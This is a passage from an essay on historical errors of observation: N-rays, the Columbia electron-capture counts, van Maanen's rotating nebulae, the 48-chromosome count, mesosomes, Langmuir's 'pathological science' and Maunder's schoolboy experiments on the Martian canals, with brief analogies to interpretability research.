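The next experiment used a prism, this time made of aluminium. The rays passed through a slit about 3 millimetres wide in a wet cardboard screen (water blocked N-rays, according to Blondlot) and then through the prism, which was said to spread them into a spectrum. To find the bright places in the spectrum, the experimenter used a fine screw to move a line of luminous paint, perhaps half a millimetre wide, across it. He said that moving the line by less than a tenth of a millimetre changed its brightness.

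A slit 3 millimetres wide could hardly have separated rays only 0.1 millimetres apart. Each kind of ray forms a band about as wide as the slit, so two bands shifted apart by 0.1 millimetres still overlap across about 97% of their width, and the eye would see one broad smear. The painted line was also five times as wide as the details it was used to locate. When Wood expressed surprise, his hosts told him that this was one of the inexplicable and astounding properties of the rays.

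Wood then removed the prism in the dark. The positions of the bright and dark places did not seem to change, although nothing was left to bend the rays. This is the most famous moment of the affair, but Wood described it in only part of a sentence and did not say how many readings followed.

Wood recorded the next test more carefully. He placed the prism with its thin edge to the left or right and asked his hosts to work out which from the painted line. Turning the prism would have moved a real spectrum to the other side, so this should have been easy. They tried three times and were wrong every time. Someone guessing would get all three wrong one time in eight, so the result is consistent with guessing and very hard to reconcile with a spectrum they could see. They put the failure down to fatigue.

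The last demonstrations used a large steel file, since hardened steel was one of Blondlot's sources of N-rays. Circles of luminous paint were supposed to look sharper when the file came near them. Wood held the file behind his back and moved his arm slightly towards the circles and away again, and his host, whom he called his colleague, described the same changes. Next, in a dim room, the host said that he could make out the hands of a clock when the file was near his eyes but not when it was gone. Wood offered to hold the file for him and secretly replaced it with a piece of wood of the same size and shape, but the host still saw the hands.

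This test is weaker evidence than the judgments about the hand and the prism, which do not depend on which materials give off N-rays. A determined believer could have objected to it because the *New Zealand Times* listed wood among the sources of N-rays and the demonstration at Nancy used a cane. However, the cane had to be bent, and Wood's piece was under no strain.

### Photographs of the spark

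Photographs gave Blondlot one kind of evidence that did not seem to depend on anyone's eyes. N-rays left no mark on a photographic plate, but if they brightened a spark, a photograph of the spark should show it. He photographed a spark with and without the rays, and the images made with the rays were clearly brighter. People could not agree whether Lampland's pictures of Mars showed any canals, but anyone could see the difference in Blondlot's photographs, and the dispute was about what had caused it.

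Critics said the spark was too unsteady to support any conclusion. *Photographic Records of the Action of N-Rays*, a report from the period, describes how Blondlot responded with further experiments and extra precautions. Wood saw some of the photographs and watched his hosts make one. He estimated that the spark's brightness constantly varied by 25%, which he thought was enough to make accurate work impossible.

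The method of exposure worried him too. The experimenter built up the two images side by side in five-second exposures, moving the plate holder back and forth by hand. The experimenter knew which side was getting the rays and could have held the plate there a fraction of a second longer without meaning to.

The two faults behave differently when someone repeats the exposure. If the spark varies at random by about 25% from one instalment to the next, the error in the average over n instalments is roughly

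25% / √n

which comes to 5% after 25 instalments. But an experimenter who gives one side 5.5 seconds each time instead of 5 makes that image 10% brighter in exposure, and it stays 10% after 25 instalments or after a thousand. So patience would have made the photographs look more convincing without making them any more reliable.

Wood's hosts replied that they sometimes swapped the screens that blocked or passed the rays, which changed the favoured side. Wood pointed out that the experimenter knew about the swap. He was also unwilling to believe that a photographic plate would show so distinctly a change too small for the average eye to notice as the rays went on and off.

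### The test Wood proposed

Wood suggested a way to settle the matter in a day, using two screens that were identical except that one would contain wet paper and the other dry. Each screen would have a few sheets of paper between two thin sheets of aluminium, with the edges sealed with wax. Blondlot had reported that N-rays pass through aluminium and dry paper but not through water, so the wet screen should block them and the dry one should let them through.

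One person would then choose a screen for each photograph and record the choice, while another made the exposures without knowing which screen was in place. They would take a dozen or more photographs. The first person would sometimes leave the same screen in for two or three in a row, so that the person at the camera could not assume it changed every time. If a coin toss decided the screen for each of 12 photographs, someone guessing would have a 1 in 4,096 chance of matching the whole record.

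With this design, the spark was still unsteady and the plate holder was still operated by hand. The only change was that the experimenter no longer knew which image ought to be brighter, so neither fault could consistently favour the rays. Wood also urged believers and doubters to experiment together, as two physicists had done the year before in a dispute over whether a moving electric charge produces magnetism.

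A French translation of the letter appeared in the *Revue scientifique* on 22 October 1904, and the magazine then asked leading scientists for their views. The answers in *Les rayons N existent-ils?* (1904) show how much belief in the rays rested on trust. Marcellin Berthelot, a permanent secretary of the Academy, believed in them but had done no experiments himself. He relied on Blondlot's work and on confirmations by very serious people he declined to name. The physicist Edmond Bouty refused to give an opinion because he thought he could form one only after long research of his own.

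Henri Pellat, a physicist at the Sorbonne, had never managed to see the rays, but he was certain they existed because he thought Blondlot was too good a scientist to deceive himself. He suggested that perhaps only some young and normal eyes could detect them. He told the story of the missing prism, about an unnamed "distinguished" physicist, as an example of what suggestion can do, yet he still trusted Blondlot. In the interview, the idea that an observer must know what he should see in order to see it is also called the negation of the experimental method. Lowell had given much the same advice, to know what to look for, to beginners looking for canals.

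Some defenders of N-rays claimed that only the Latin peoples had eyes good enough to see them. They said that fog had dulled the eyes of the British and that beer had dulled the eyes of the Germans.

The *Revue scientifique* proposed a blind test even simpler than Wood's. Someone would seal lead in some small boxes and hardened steel in other, identical-looking ones, and Blondlot or his assistants would say which held the steel. Blondlot had found the N-ray phenomena steady enough to measure a refractive index to three decimal places, but he refused the test. According to The Spectator, he said that the phenomena were "far too delicate for such a trial" and left everyone to form an opinion from their own experiments or from their confidence in other people's.

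After that, papers on N-rays practically stopped. Blondlot retired early in 1909 and, according to Bloch, still believed in his discovery when he died in 1930.

### Did one visitor end the affair?

In the popular version, as told by MIT Libraries (2011), Wood put the prism in his pocket, and his letter ended scientists' interest in N-rays. Tes' *Historic Blunders* adds that an assistant saw Wood putting the prism back, thought he was removing it, and then failed to see any rays although the apparatus was complete. That would have been a good control experiment, but neither it nor the pocket appears in Wood's 1904 letter. The sociologist Malcolm Ashmore criticized the legend in detail in his 1993 article *The Theatre of the Blind*.

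The timing suggests that Wood's letter helped end support for N-rays. Hines, in *What Ever Happened to n-Rays?*, quotes the historian Mary Jo Nye's finding that the Academy received only one more report confirming the rays in the years after the letter. But Martins shows that attacks on the rays were already very strong in France and abroad by the middle of 1904, before Wood went to Nancy. Some early defenders had gone quiet, and others had retracted their claims. Piéron was also campaigning against the rays, and he later attributed the whole belief to auto-suggestion. Wood himself gave the many failed attempts to detect the rays as a reason for his trip. His letter probably mattered most to people who had seen nothing and wondered whether they were at fault.

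Historians also object to portraying Blondlot as a fool. Martins finds no elementary blunders in Blondlot's papers, although the chemist Irving Langmuir later made N-rays a standard example of "pathological science". Bloch thinks Blondlot relied too much on his mechanic, who built good apparatus but had no training in physics and probably saw whatever he was told to see. If so, the mechanic's agreement was a very weak check on Blondlot's observations.

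Martins goes further and argues that the evidence available at the time could not establish that N-rays did not exist. Strictly speaking this is right, because a failed demonstration can't rule out a weaker, undetected effect. But Wood undermined the main reason for believing in N-rays, which was the reports from the laboratory where they were discovered. He showed that people there went on reporting the rays whether or not his hand was in the way, the prism was in place or the file had been replaced with something else.

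## Errors made with instruments, counts and prepared specimens

The canals and the N-rays both depended on how observers judged the look of a faint thing. Physicists, astronomers and biologists in the twentieth century also reported things that were not there, sometimes for decades, even when they relied on counts, measurements or instruments instead.

### Counting flashes at Columbia

In 1929 Bergen Davis and A. H. Barnes, physicists at Columbia University, sent alpha particles (helium nuclei, which carry two positive charges) down a tube alongside a stream of electrons, whose speed they set with a voltage. An alpha particle that picked up an electron would lose half its charge, so a magnet would bend its path only half as much and it would land in a different place on a screen that flashed when struck. Barnes counted the flashes through a microscope in a dark room. In principle, this design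 made any capture easy to detect, as Webster and Rutherford (1931) noted in *The Capture of Electrons by α-Particles*.

At 590 volts the electrons kept pace with the alpha particles, so some capture there would have made sense. Davis and Barnes also reported it at ten or twelve other voltages, which matched the electron speeds in Niels Bohr's theory of the atom. About 80% of the alpha particles captured an electron at each of these voltages, and almost none did if the voltage was off by a hundredth of a volt. This was odd, because an electron settling into an orbit should give off energy, and nobody had detected any. But the match with Bohr's theory was impressive enough that Arnold Sommerfeld, a leading theorist, worked on an explanation.

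Davis presented the results that April at General Electric's laboratory in Schenectady, where the chemist Irving Langmuir was in the audience. According to *Davis-Barnes Effect*, a transcript of a talk Langmuir gave in 1953, Langmuir asked how anyone could have searched the whole range. Covering 330 to 900 volts in steps of a hundredth of a volt takes 57,000 settings. With one two-minute count per setting, that is more than ten months of work at six hours a day, and Davis and Barnes repeated each count ten or fifteen times. Davis explained that early results had agreed with Bohr's theory, so they knew where to look, and if a peak was not quite there they explored nearby until they found it. He added that capture stayed at 80% even when the filament supplying the electrons was at room temperature and gave off hardly any.

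Langmuir and a colleague, C. W. Hewlett, went to see the experiment two days later. Barnes counted 52 flashes at 325.01 volts and 48 at 325.02. He then tried 325.015, counted 107, and had his peak. Flashes arrive at random, so a count of N usually varies by about √N, and the difference between 52 and 107 is over four times its expected error:

(107 − 52) / √(107 + 52) ≈ 4.4

A standard significance test is valid only if the counting stays the same. That peak would have passed such a test, but Langmuir used a stopwatch and found that Barnes's "two minutes" lasted anywhere from 70 to 115 seconds, a variation that alone could turn 65 flashes into 107.

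Langmuir then wrote out random sequences of voltage on and voltage off for Barnes's assistant, Hull, to follow. Barnes's counts matched the sequences because, as Langmuir eventually noticed, Hull sat back in his chair when he had no voltage to regulate, and Barnes could see him by the light on the meter. So Langmuir whispered to Hull to switch between 325 and 320 volts and to regulate both with equal care. Barnes took twelve more readings and got about half of them right.

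Barnes immediately blamed gas in the tube. Davis could not believe the result, because he remembered finding the first peaks before he knew they fitted Bohr's theory. Davis presented the work to the National Academy of Sciences anyway. Langmuir and Hall note in *Pathological Science* that Barnes published a paper on it eight months after the visit.

Davis and Barnes retracted their claim in 1931, after building four new tubes and replacing the human counter with a Geiger counter. Stone's *Pathological Science*, a physicist's review of such errors, quotes the retraction at length. According to it, they had worried about suggestion from the start. To test for it, they had changed the voltage without telling Barnes and bent the electron stream with a small magnet, and he had noticed each change immediately. They thought these checks entirely adequate. Nobody knows how Barnes passed them, but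 Hull's chair suggests that he may have picked up the answers some other way. A blind test shows little if the observer can do that. The fuzzing runs that Chen examined have a similar flaw, because the position of the strongest token gives away the answer to anyone who notices it.

### Measuring the rotation of nebulae

Around 1920 astronomers disagreed about whether spiral nebulae were separate galaxies or smaller objects inside our own. Adriaan van Maanen, a Dutch astronomer at the Mount Wilson Observatory in California, seemed to have settled the question by measurement. He compared photographic plates of the same nebula taken years apart, using a blink stereocomparator, which switches rapidly between two images. Berry College's *SpiralNebulaRotation* explains that he lined up the foreground stars and measured how far points in the nebula had shifted against them. He reported on seven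 spirals and found rotation in all of them, always in the same direction relative to the spiral arms.

If a nebula visibly turns within a few years, it can't be very far away. The speed of a point in kilometres per second is

v = 4.74 μ d

where μ is its apparent motion in arcseconds per year and d is its distance in parsecs (a parsec is about 3.26 light-years). For the nebula M101, van Maanen's rotation came to about 0.022 arcseconds per year. M101 is now known to be about 6.4 million parsecs away, which would give a speed of some 670,000 kilometres per second, more than twice the speed of light. American Institute of Physics' *Evidence that Supported Doubts that Spiral Nebulae are Separate Galaxies* calls these measurements the most compelling objection to separate galaxies. Harlow Shapley relied on them in a famous debate on the subject in 1920, according to Linda Hall Library's *Adriaan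 van Maanen*.

Astronomers had good reasons to trust van Maanen. *Adrian van Maanen and the Rotation of the Spiral Nebulae* mentions his reputation as a meticulous observer and his doctoral work on the motions of 1,418 stars, which required the same skills as his work on nebulae. When the Swedish astronomer Knut Lundmark measured the nebula M33 and found shifts in random directions, he concluded that the rotations van Maanen had reported came from personal error. Van Maanen replied by reviewing possible errors in the telescope, the plates and the measuring instrument. Lundmark published a discussion of the errors in 1927, according to the bibliography in *Maanen, Adriaan van*. Shapley misremembered this in a later memoir, quoted in *van maanen feud* on knutlundmark.se, where he wrote that Lundmark was too much of a gentleman to criticise the figures publicly.

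By then Edwin Hubble, also at Mount Wilson, had found pulsating stars in the Andromeda nebula. Their pulsation let him work out their true brightness, and so their distance, which put the nebula far outside our galaxy. This meant that van Maanen had to be wrong, but it didn't explain his error. Hubble (1935), in *Angular Rotations of Spiral Nebulae*, remeasured four of the nebulae, mostly using van Maanen's early plates. If the rotations were real, points in the nebulae should have moved by an average of 0.0155 millimetres on the plates. Hubble measured an average of 0.000, with an uncertainty of about 0.002 for each nebula. Two colleagues, Nicholson and Baade, measured some of the plates independently and agreed with him. Because he and van Maanen had used so many of the same plates, Hubble could conclude that one of the two sets of measurements contained a systematic measuring error.

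At van Maanen's rate, two plates taken five years apart would differ by only 0.004 millimetres, or twice Hubble's uncertainty. But noise alone doesn't explain the result, because if each direction of rotation were a coin toss, all seven nebulae would agree only one time in 64. Hubble privately tried to explain the result by random errors and failed. The American Institute of Physics concludes that van Maanen saw what he expected to see, whereas the Linda Hall Library holds that nobody knows what went wrong. Expectation is a plausible cause, since he could see which way the arms curved while he measured. It would have been easy to test by giving him pairs of plates without saying which was older. If the plates were swapped, a real rotation would appear reversed, but a habit of seeing motion along the arms would still produce the same direction. Van Maanen never withdrew his results, though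 he conceded in a note printed after Hubble's that they should be viewed "with reserve".

### Forty-eight chromosomes

For more than thirty years, biology textbooks gave the human chromosome number as 48. The correct number is 46. The error came mainly from Theophilus Painter, a zoologist at the University of Texas, who examined thin slices of human testis in the early 1920s. The chromosomes in these slices were crowded and overlapping, and slicing the tissue could cut a chromosome into two pieces. In a preliminary report in 1921, Painter wrote that his clearest cells appeared to have 46, but by 1923 he had settled on 48.

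Other researchers then counted 48 as well. Unlike Martian canals, chromosomes are real and clearly visible through a good microscope. The difficulty was deciding whether a dark shape was one bent chromosome or two lying across each other. Someone who expects 48 will stop counting at 48, but has a reason to recheck the cell after getting 46 and will probably find two shapes that could be split.

Better preparation made the count easier. In 1952 T. C. Hsu described how a dilute salt solution swells cells and spreads their chromosomes apart, but he still reported 48. In Lund, Sweden, Joe Hin Tjio and Albert Levan combined the swelling with a drug that stops cells in the middle of dividing, and squashed the cells flat. They found 46 chromosomes in lung cells from human embryos and published the result in 1956. Tjio and Levan mentioned in their paper that colleagues had earlier given up a study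 of embryonic liver cells because they kept counting 46 chromosomes instead of 48. Charles Ford and John Hamerton soon confirmed the new number in testis, the tissue Painter had used.

Something similar happened in particle physics. In 1977 a group in Hamburg reported a particle called the F meson from a handful of events. Its mass was usually quoted as 2,020 to 2,030 MeV. A group at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, then found weak signals at 2,020, and another experiment got 2,017 from a single decay. In 1983 the CLEO experiment in the United States found a much clearer peak at 1,970, which three other groups quickly confirmed. Stone, who worked on CLEO, says he had to go through the earlier experiments one by one before his own collaborators would believe the new result. He thinks the Hamburg result gave the later groups enough confidence to publish bumps that were chance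 fluctuations. If he is right, the apparent confirmations of the Hamburg result were not independent, even though different people made them with different equipment.

### The mesosome

An electron microscope shows far more detail than an ordinary one, but the specimen has to survive a vacuum and be thin enough for electrons to pass through. Biologists in the 1950s therefore fixed bacteria with chemicals such as osmium tetroxide, removed the water, embedded them in plastic and sliced them. Many slices showed pouches of folded membrane attached to the cell membrane. By 1960 biologists were calling these pouches mesosomes.

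Mesosomes were easy to see, and different laboratories photographed them in many species. Bacteria lack mitochondria, which release energy in animal and plant cells, and the spindle, which pulls chromosomes apart when those cells divide. Researchers proposed that mesosomes did both jobs in bacteria, and looked for evidence that they also helped to build cell walls.

Doubts grew when microbiologists began to freeze bacteria rapidly instead of fixing them with chemicals. Cells that were chemically fixed before freezing had plenty of mesosomes, whereas cells frozen directly had few or none. Freezing could have destroyed the mesosomes, but their number and size also changed with the fixation method, which is hard to explain if they were there beforehand. By the 1980s most microbiologists had concluded that the chemicals disturbed the membrane and made it fold.

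Philosophers of science still disagree about how microbiologists reached that conclusion. Nicolas Rasmussen argued in 1993 that they had followed no general rule for telling facts from artefacts. Sylvia Culp replied that they had relied on agreement between methods that work in different ways. Culp's account fits the freezing evidence well, though microbiologists had to decide which methods counted as different enough.

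A blind test would not have helped here, because a microscopist who had never heard of mesosomes would have drawn them just the same. Repetition in other laboratories did not help either, as long as those laboratories prepared their cells in much the same way. This case most resembles feature absorption in a sparse autoencoder, where the training method produces an exception that every careful reader sees. Suspicion alone does not prove that a structure is an artefact. The Golgi apparatus, another folded membrane, is real, though many biologists long dismissed it as an artefact of staining.

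### Langmuir's symptoms

Langmuir gave his 1953 talk to colleagues at a General Electric laboratory, and called his subject "pathological science", the science of things that aren't so. He had in mind honest people who fool themselves. He listed six symptoms, which Stone reproduces:

1. A barely detectable cause produces the largest effect, and the size of the effect hardly depends on the strength of the cause.
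2. The effect stays close to the limit of detection, or needs a great many measurements because each one is so weak.
3. Its discoverers claim great accuracy.
4. They propose fantastic theories that contradict experience.
5. They meet criticism with excuses made up on the spot.
6. The share of supporters rises to about half and then falls away.

The Columbia experiment matches the first five items on Langmuir's list almost perfectly, but this doesn't test the list, because he wrote it with that experiment and N-rays in mind. Even so, the sixth item fits poorly. Langmuir said that sending Bohr a copy of his 22-page criticism stopped most attempts to repeat the work before support could build up.

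Langmuir's list does worse on cases he did not use. Van Maanen's rotations were close to the limit of detection, but his conclusion that the nebulae were nearby was respectable at the time, and the supposedly fantastic theory that they were separate galaxies was correct. The count of 48 human chromosomes shows almost none of the symptoms. Nobody proposed a strange theory or claimed remarkable precision, and support was close to unanimous for three decades. Mesosomes were large, clear and theoretically convenient, so a biologist applying the list in 1965 would have had no reason to doubt them.

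Good work often has these symptoms too. *Physics Today* printed the talk in 1989, and the most careful of the readers' replies, by Christopher Cooper, appears in the magazine's *Second Opinions on 'Pathological Science'*. He points out that if working near the limit of detection were a fault, scientists would have to throw out a very large part of modern experimental work. A claim of great accuracy may be true, a "fantastic" theory may just be new, and any scientist defending a favourite idea, orthodox or not, will offer quick explanations for awkward results. Cooper sees real diagnostic value only in the first symptom, and even that would cast suspicion on the Michelson–Morley experiment, which found no sign of the Earth's motion through the supposed ether. He could not think of one controversial experiment that a hostile critic couldn't have labelled pathological. He argues that Langmuir's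 cases came from biased measurement or biased selection of data, and that the remedy is to judge results blind or fix the criteria in advance.

Another letter, from K. Ramakrishna Rao, disputes Langmuir's account of J. B. Rhine, who claimed to have experimental evidence for extrasensory perception. Langmuir had implied that Rhine hid a series with low scores. Rao says that Rhine published it, with an average of 4.89 correct guesses where chance gives 5. Rao ran the institution Rhine founded, so he had a reason to defend him, but it is easy to check whether the series was published. Rao also quotes a 1938 newspaper report in which Langmuir admitted that he could find nothing wrong with Rhine's experiments but still felt they had all the signs of being wrong. This is the misuse Cooper feared, dismissing a result for its symptoms without finding the fault. Langmuir's account of Columbia is better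 supported. He gave it 24 years later, but he had his notes and his long letter, and the retraction supports the main points.

Knowing the symptoms didn't protect Langmuir. Robert Fleagle, a meteorologist, recalls in the same pages that Langmuir seeded clouds in New Mexico with silver iodide every seven days and convinced himself that this changed rainfall across much of the United States. A panel of the American Meteorological Society found that the evidence did not show this effect by any acceptable standard. As far as Fleagle knew, Langmuir never changed his mind.

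The list also omits a fault that Stone found in later, more automated work. In the 1960s, two experiments at CERN reported that the peak marking a particle called the A₂ had a dip in the middle, as if it were two particles. One of the physicists told Stone that whenever a run failed to show the dip, they checked the apparatus and always found something wrong. Stone asked whether they also checked it when the dip appeared, and got no answer. This account rests on Stone's recollection of the conversation. Even if every fault they found was real, checking only the runs without a dip would have led them to discard evidence against it. Interpretability researchers would make the same mistake if they looked for bugs in their code only when a sparse autoencoder produced features they could not interpret.

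By the early 1970s, the dip had disappeared in new experiments. The table lists it with the other errors. Blind testing mattered most where an observer had to judge something faint. Researchers recognized the mesosome as an artifact only when they prepared the specimens by a different method.

| Error | How faint the signal was | What observers expected | Did they know the condition? | How it spread | What exposed it |
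|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canals of Mars | Brief glimpses near the limit of vision | The lines on earlier maps | Yes | Maps, books and lectures | A larger telescope, photographs, then spacecraft |
| Mercury's 88-day rotation | Faint markings | The same markings each time | Yes | Later observers drew matching maps | Radar |
| Spokes on Venus | Distinct to Lowell, invisible to most others | Fixed markings, once he had mapped them | Yes | Hardly at all | Other observers saw nothing |
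| N-rays | Slight changes in a dim light | A new radiation | Yes, until Wood's visit | Journals and demonstrations | Secret changes to the apparatus, failed repeats |
| Electron capture at Columbia | Dim flashes, some at the edge of view | Peaks at Bohr's voltages | Yes, even in some "blind" checks | Talks and articles | Better-hidden voltage changes, a Geiger counter |
| Rotating nebulae | Thousandths of a millimetre | Possibly motion along the arms | They could see the arms | Van Maanen's reputation, Shapley's support | Distances to the nebulae, remeasured plates |
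| 48 chromosomes | Clear but crowded | 48 | They knew the accepted number | Textbooks and repeated counts | Cells swollen and flattened to separate the chromosomes |
| Mesosomes | Large and clear | A structure to do known jobs | Made no difference | Many laboratories used similar chemicals | Rapid freezing |
| Split A₂ peak | A dip in a curve | A dip | Yes | Other groups reported small dips | New experiments |
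| F meson at 2,020 MeV | A few events and weak bumps | The published mass | Yes | Later groups trusted the first result | A much clearer peak at 1,970 |

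## Experiments on what observers see

Lowell and Blondlot hoped to see something, so we can't tell from their mistakes whether an observer without such hopes would have made them too. We also can't compare Lowell's drawings with the image in his eyepiece. An experimenter can avoid both problems by making the object and showing it to people who have never heard of the dispute.

Joseph Evans and Walter Maunder ran thirteen experiments of this kind between July 1902 and May 1903, and describe them in *Experiments as to the Actuality of the "Canals" observed on Mars*. Maunder was an astronomer at the Royal Observatory in Greenwich. Evans was headmaster of the nearby Royal Hospital School, and his pupils were the observers.

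### A class of boys and a paper planet

Most of the boys were between twelve and fourteen. None of them knew how Mars looks in a telescope or that anyone was arguing about it. In most of the experiments, about twenty of them sat at measured distances from a round picture of the planet, 3 to 6 inches across, in a room with a glass roof. Each boy had a sheet of paper with an empty circle on it. Evans and Maunder told the boys to draw everything they could see and be sure of, gave no hint about lines or dots, and watched to make sure nobody copied.

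The experimenters considered three explanations of the canals. Nathaniel Green, who had drawn Mars in 1877, thought the canals were the edges of areas that differed slightly in shade. B. W. Lane thought the outlines of the bright regions made people imagine lines across them. Maunder had suggested in 1894 that the eye was combining details too small to see individually. The boys had no theory, but Maunder had one to defend, and he and his fellow experimenter knew what was on the disc when they decided which pencil marks counted as canals.

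The first disc was mostly smooth white, with hard black shapes for the dark regions and six black dots. Five of the six boys sitting about 35 feet away joined some of the dots with fine straight lines, and extended some of the lines to the edge of the planet. The other fourteen boys, some nearer and some farther away, drew no lines. Evans and Maunder thought the drawings proved that the boys had not copied one another, and in later experiments they also moved boys from row to row.

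The fullest results came from a pencil drawing based on one of Schiaparelli's. Evans and Maunder left out his canals, scattered small irregular marks at random and added winding, river-like marks that ran into two of the dark bays. Thirty-nine boys copied the drawing, and sixteen of them copied it again from a closer seat. The 55 copies contained 147 canals. *Maunder's perception experiments* (RH, 2009) reproduces the drawing with six of the copies and notes that boys in the middle rows were especially likely to draw canals.

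| Distance in feet (rounded) | Drawings | Canals | Canals per drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 2 | 4 | 2.00 |
| 17 | 8 | 26 | 3.25 |
| 19 | 5 | 16 | 3.20 |
| 23 | 9 | 36 | 4.00 |
| 25 | 3 | 15 | 5.00 |
| 28 | 8 | 21 | 2.63 |
| 33 | 9 | 15 | 1.67 |
| 37 | 11 | 14 | 1.27 |

The peak of 5.0 comes from three drawings and the 2.0 at the front from two, so neither figure means much alone. But larger groups show the same rise and fall. The 15 drawings made from 19 feet or closer average 3.1 canals, the 12 from 23 and 25 feet average 4.3, and the 28 from farther back average 1.8. The counts at the front are a little puzzling, because Evans and Maunder wrote that the boys they moved up to 15 and 17 feet were too close to confuse any details. Perhaps Evans and Maunder counted some accurate copies of the winding marks as canals.

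### Why the lines appeared at middle distances

The same drawings show how sharp the boys' eyes were. They usually missed a single black dot less than about 40 arcseconds across, or about 1.5 millimetres at 25 feet (the full Moon is about 1,800 arcseconds across). They needed a gap of about 140 arcseconds, or about 5 millimetres at the same distance, to tell two neighbouring points apart.

Between those limits, a boy can tell that something dark is there but not what it is. Two dots 3 millimetres apart look like one short streak, and a ragged trail of dots looks like a long one. From much closer he sees the dots, and from much farther back the paper looks blank. That is why the canals were most common a little beyond the limit of distinct vision.

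Lines are also easier to see than dots. Lowell had found that he could still see a wire against the sky when its apparent width was only about 0.7 arcseconds, roughly a fiftieth of the width at which the boys could no longer see a dot. Evans and Maunder found that dots too small to see individually could still look like a canal if they were fairly close together, presumably because the eye adds up the darkness along the line.

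But blurring doesn't explain everything. On the first disc, boys drew lines across blank white paper, where there was nothing to blur. Evans and Maunder insisted that something on the original had prompted every false canal. They may be right, but a dot at either end is a weak prompt for a line. The boys seem to have been filling in a pattern as well as failing to make out detail.

### Discs with real lines and a disc with no detail

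Evans and Maunder also tested how the boys would draw lines that were really there. They gave eleven boys a disc with canals copied from one of Lowell's drawings. Ten drew the canals strongly and without hesitation, including all three who sat about 37 feet away. The other boy, who sat at a middle distance, shaded the whole area instead.

Evans and Maunder concluded that if Mars had lines like those on the maps, every observer would see them and there would be no controversy. Lowell's experiment with a wire supports their conclusion, because it showed how thin a line the eye can detect. But they did not say how dark or wide they had made their canals, and Lowell could reply that lines on Mars are fainter and that an observer sees them through moving air.

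The effect of distance is better evidence. The boys could see the real canals from the front, middle and back, but most boys in the back row saw no canals in the scattered marks. An observer who suspects an illusion can therefore change the viewing conditions and check whether the line is still visible. Antoniadi did much the same at Meudon by using a larger telescope.

Another disc showed the dark regions but no small markings on the bright ones. None of the nineteen boys who drew it drew a canal. This counts against Lane's theory that outlines alone are enough to produce canals, although Evans and Maunder admitted that boys with some training might have drawn them. It also shows that the boys weren't drawing lines just to fill the circle or please their headmaster. The French boys whom Lowell cited, who drew no false lines, may have had a disc or a viewing distance that gave them no markings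 to join up.

Two more discs used the same Lowell drawing as the test with real canals. One had the round spots that Lowell called oases and only three short, faint canals, and all twenty boys who saw it added canals. The other had neither canals nor oases, just short wavy lines spreading out from where the oases had been. Of the ten boys who drew it, one at 24 feet produced about eighteen canals, and another at about 32 feet drew what Evans and Maunder called a "very fairly accurate representation" of Lowell's whole system, oases included. When the disc had canals but no oases, three of the eleven boys added oases. It would have been very hard to tell from the drawings alone which of these discs each boy had seen.

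### Skill, practice and agreement

The boys who copied the main features most faithfully also tended to draw the most canals. Evans and Maunder gave no figures for this, but it makes sense. A careful boy with sharp eyes is more likely than a careless one to notice something between two dark patches and try to record it. If so, the skill of the people who saw canals on Mars was not evidence that the canals were real.

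The boys drew more canals with practice. Seven who moved from the middle of the room to the back drew more than the boys who had sat there before them. They may have been remembering their first drawings, but one added a canal that he had not drawn from closer up. Lowell had promised beginners that practice would help them see the canals, but these boys drew more with practice even though their disc had none.

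Skill at drawing covers more than one ability, though. Green, a professional artist who gave Queen Victoria drawing lessons, and Schiaparelli both drew Mars in 1877. In *Two Weeks on Mars*, Sheehan, Misch and colleagues find it hard to believe that the two men were looking at the same planet. They divide the early observers into people like Green, who drew Mars as a landscape, and people like Schiaparelli and Lowell, who treated it as a set of things to outline and name. Schiaparelli knew that his hard outlines were a mapmaker's convention, but they argue that Lowell took them too literally. *Two Weeks on Mars* also reports a similar modern mistake, in which the group saw a bright band on the planet as a double canal until they examined it closely.

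Evans and Maunder found, surprisingly, that the boys agreed more about the canals than about the broad features of the drawing. One part of the disc had a grey patch, labelled Meroe Island on Schiaparelli's map. Eleven boys drew a line there, in the position of the canal Astusapes, and only three clearly drew a grey patch. Three boys added the same short canal where Schiaparelli had none, and Evans and Maunder named it Allen's Canal after one of the boys who drew it. Two boys drew one of the canals double, as Schiaparelli had.

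Part of the reason may be that observers have roughly one way to draw a straight line between two landmarks but many ways to draw the edge of a smudge. People who reduce what they see to simple shapes will therefore agree more, whether or not the shapes are there. Similarly, two researchers who describe a neural network feature in three words will agree more often than two who write a paragraph.

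### How much agreement is worth

Defenders of the canals long relied on agreement among observers. LibreTexts' *A Martian Controversy* quotes Earl Slipher, who in 1962 still held that skilled observers had no great difficulty in seeing the canals and being convinced by them. His argument holds only if there is some reason to exclude Barnard, a skilled observer who did not see them.

The Greenwich figures give a rough idea of what such agreement is worth. A report is evidence to the extent that people are more likely to make it when the thing is there than when it is not:

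strength of one report = P(report if real) / P(report if not real)

Ten of the eleven boys drew the real canals, so the top number is about 0.91. Suppose that false lines were rare, personal slips, and that each observer had a 1 in 20 chance of drawing a particular one. Three observers who all drew it would then multiply the odds that it was real by

(0.91 / 0.05)³ ≈ 6,000.

But half of the boys in the nearer rows drew Astusapes, where there was only a grey patch. With that figure, three observers who agree multiply the odds by

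(0.91 / 0.5)³ ≈ 6.

On the disc with oases, every boy drew canals that were not there. If observers are as likely to report canals when there are none as when there are some, the likelihood ratio for each report is about 1, and a thousand such reports would add no evidence that the canals exist.

The boys agreed on canals that did not exist because they had similar eyes and were looking at the same marks from similar distances. The usual precautions would not have prevented this, since the boys were honest, had no stake in the answer, worked separately and did not know what the experimenters hoped to find. Agreement is strong evidence only when observers are likely to go wrong in different ways, for example because they use different instruments. Two interpretability researchers who read the same twenty passages could easily make the same mistake, so their choosing the same label is not strong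 evidence that the label is right.

### Astronomers test themselves

Simon Newcomb, the best-known American astronomer of his day, tried a similar test on a few experienced observers instead of schoolboys and published it in the *Astrophysical Journal* in 1907. Some of them also drew faint, broken markings as continuous lines. Newcomb thought the canals were not pure invention, but the result of the eye shaping slight, irregular patches of light and shade into regular forms. Lowell disputed both the optics and the psychology in the same journal that year. The sample was very small, but the test showed that astronomical training did not reliably prevent the illusion.

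Lowell's former assistant Andrew Douglass experimented on his own vision. His short 1907 article *Is Mars Inhabited?* describes several illusions that readers could try for themselves. In one, the reader looks at a small ink spot on a white card from 6 to 12 feet away. A pale area appears around the spot, with a dark ring outside it. Douglass thought such rings explained canals that ran parallel to the planet's edge or to a large dark marking, as well as some of Schiaparelli's double canals.

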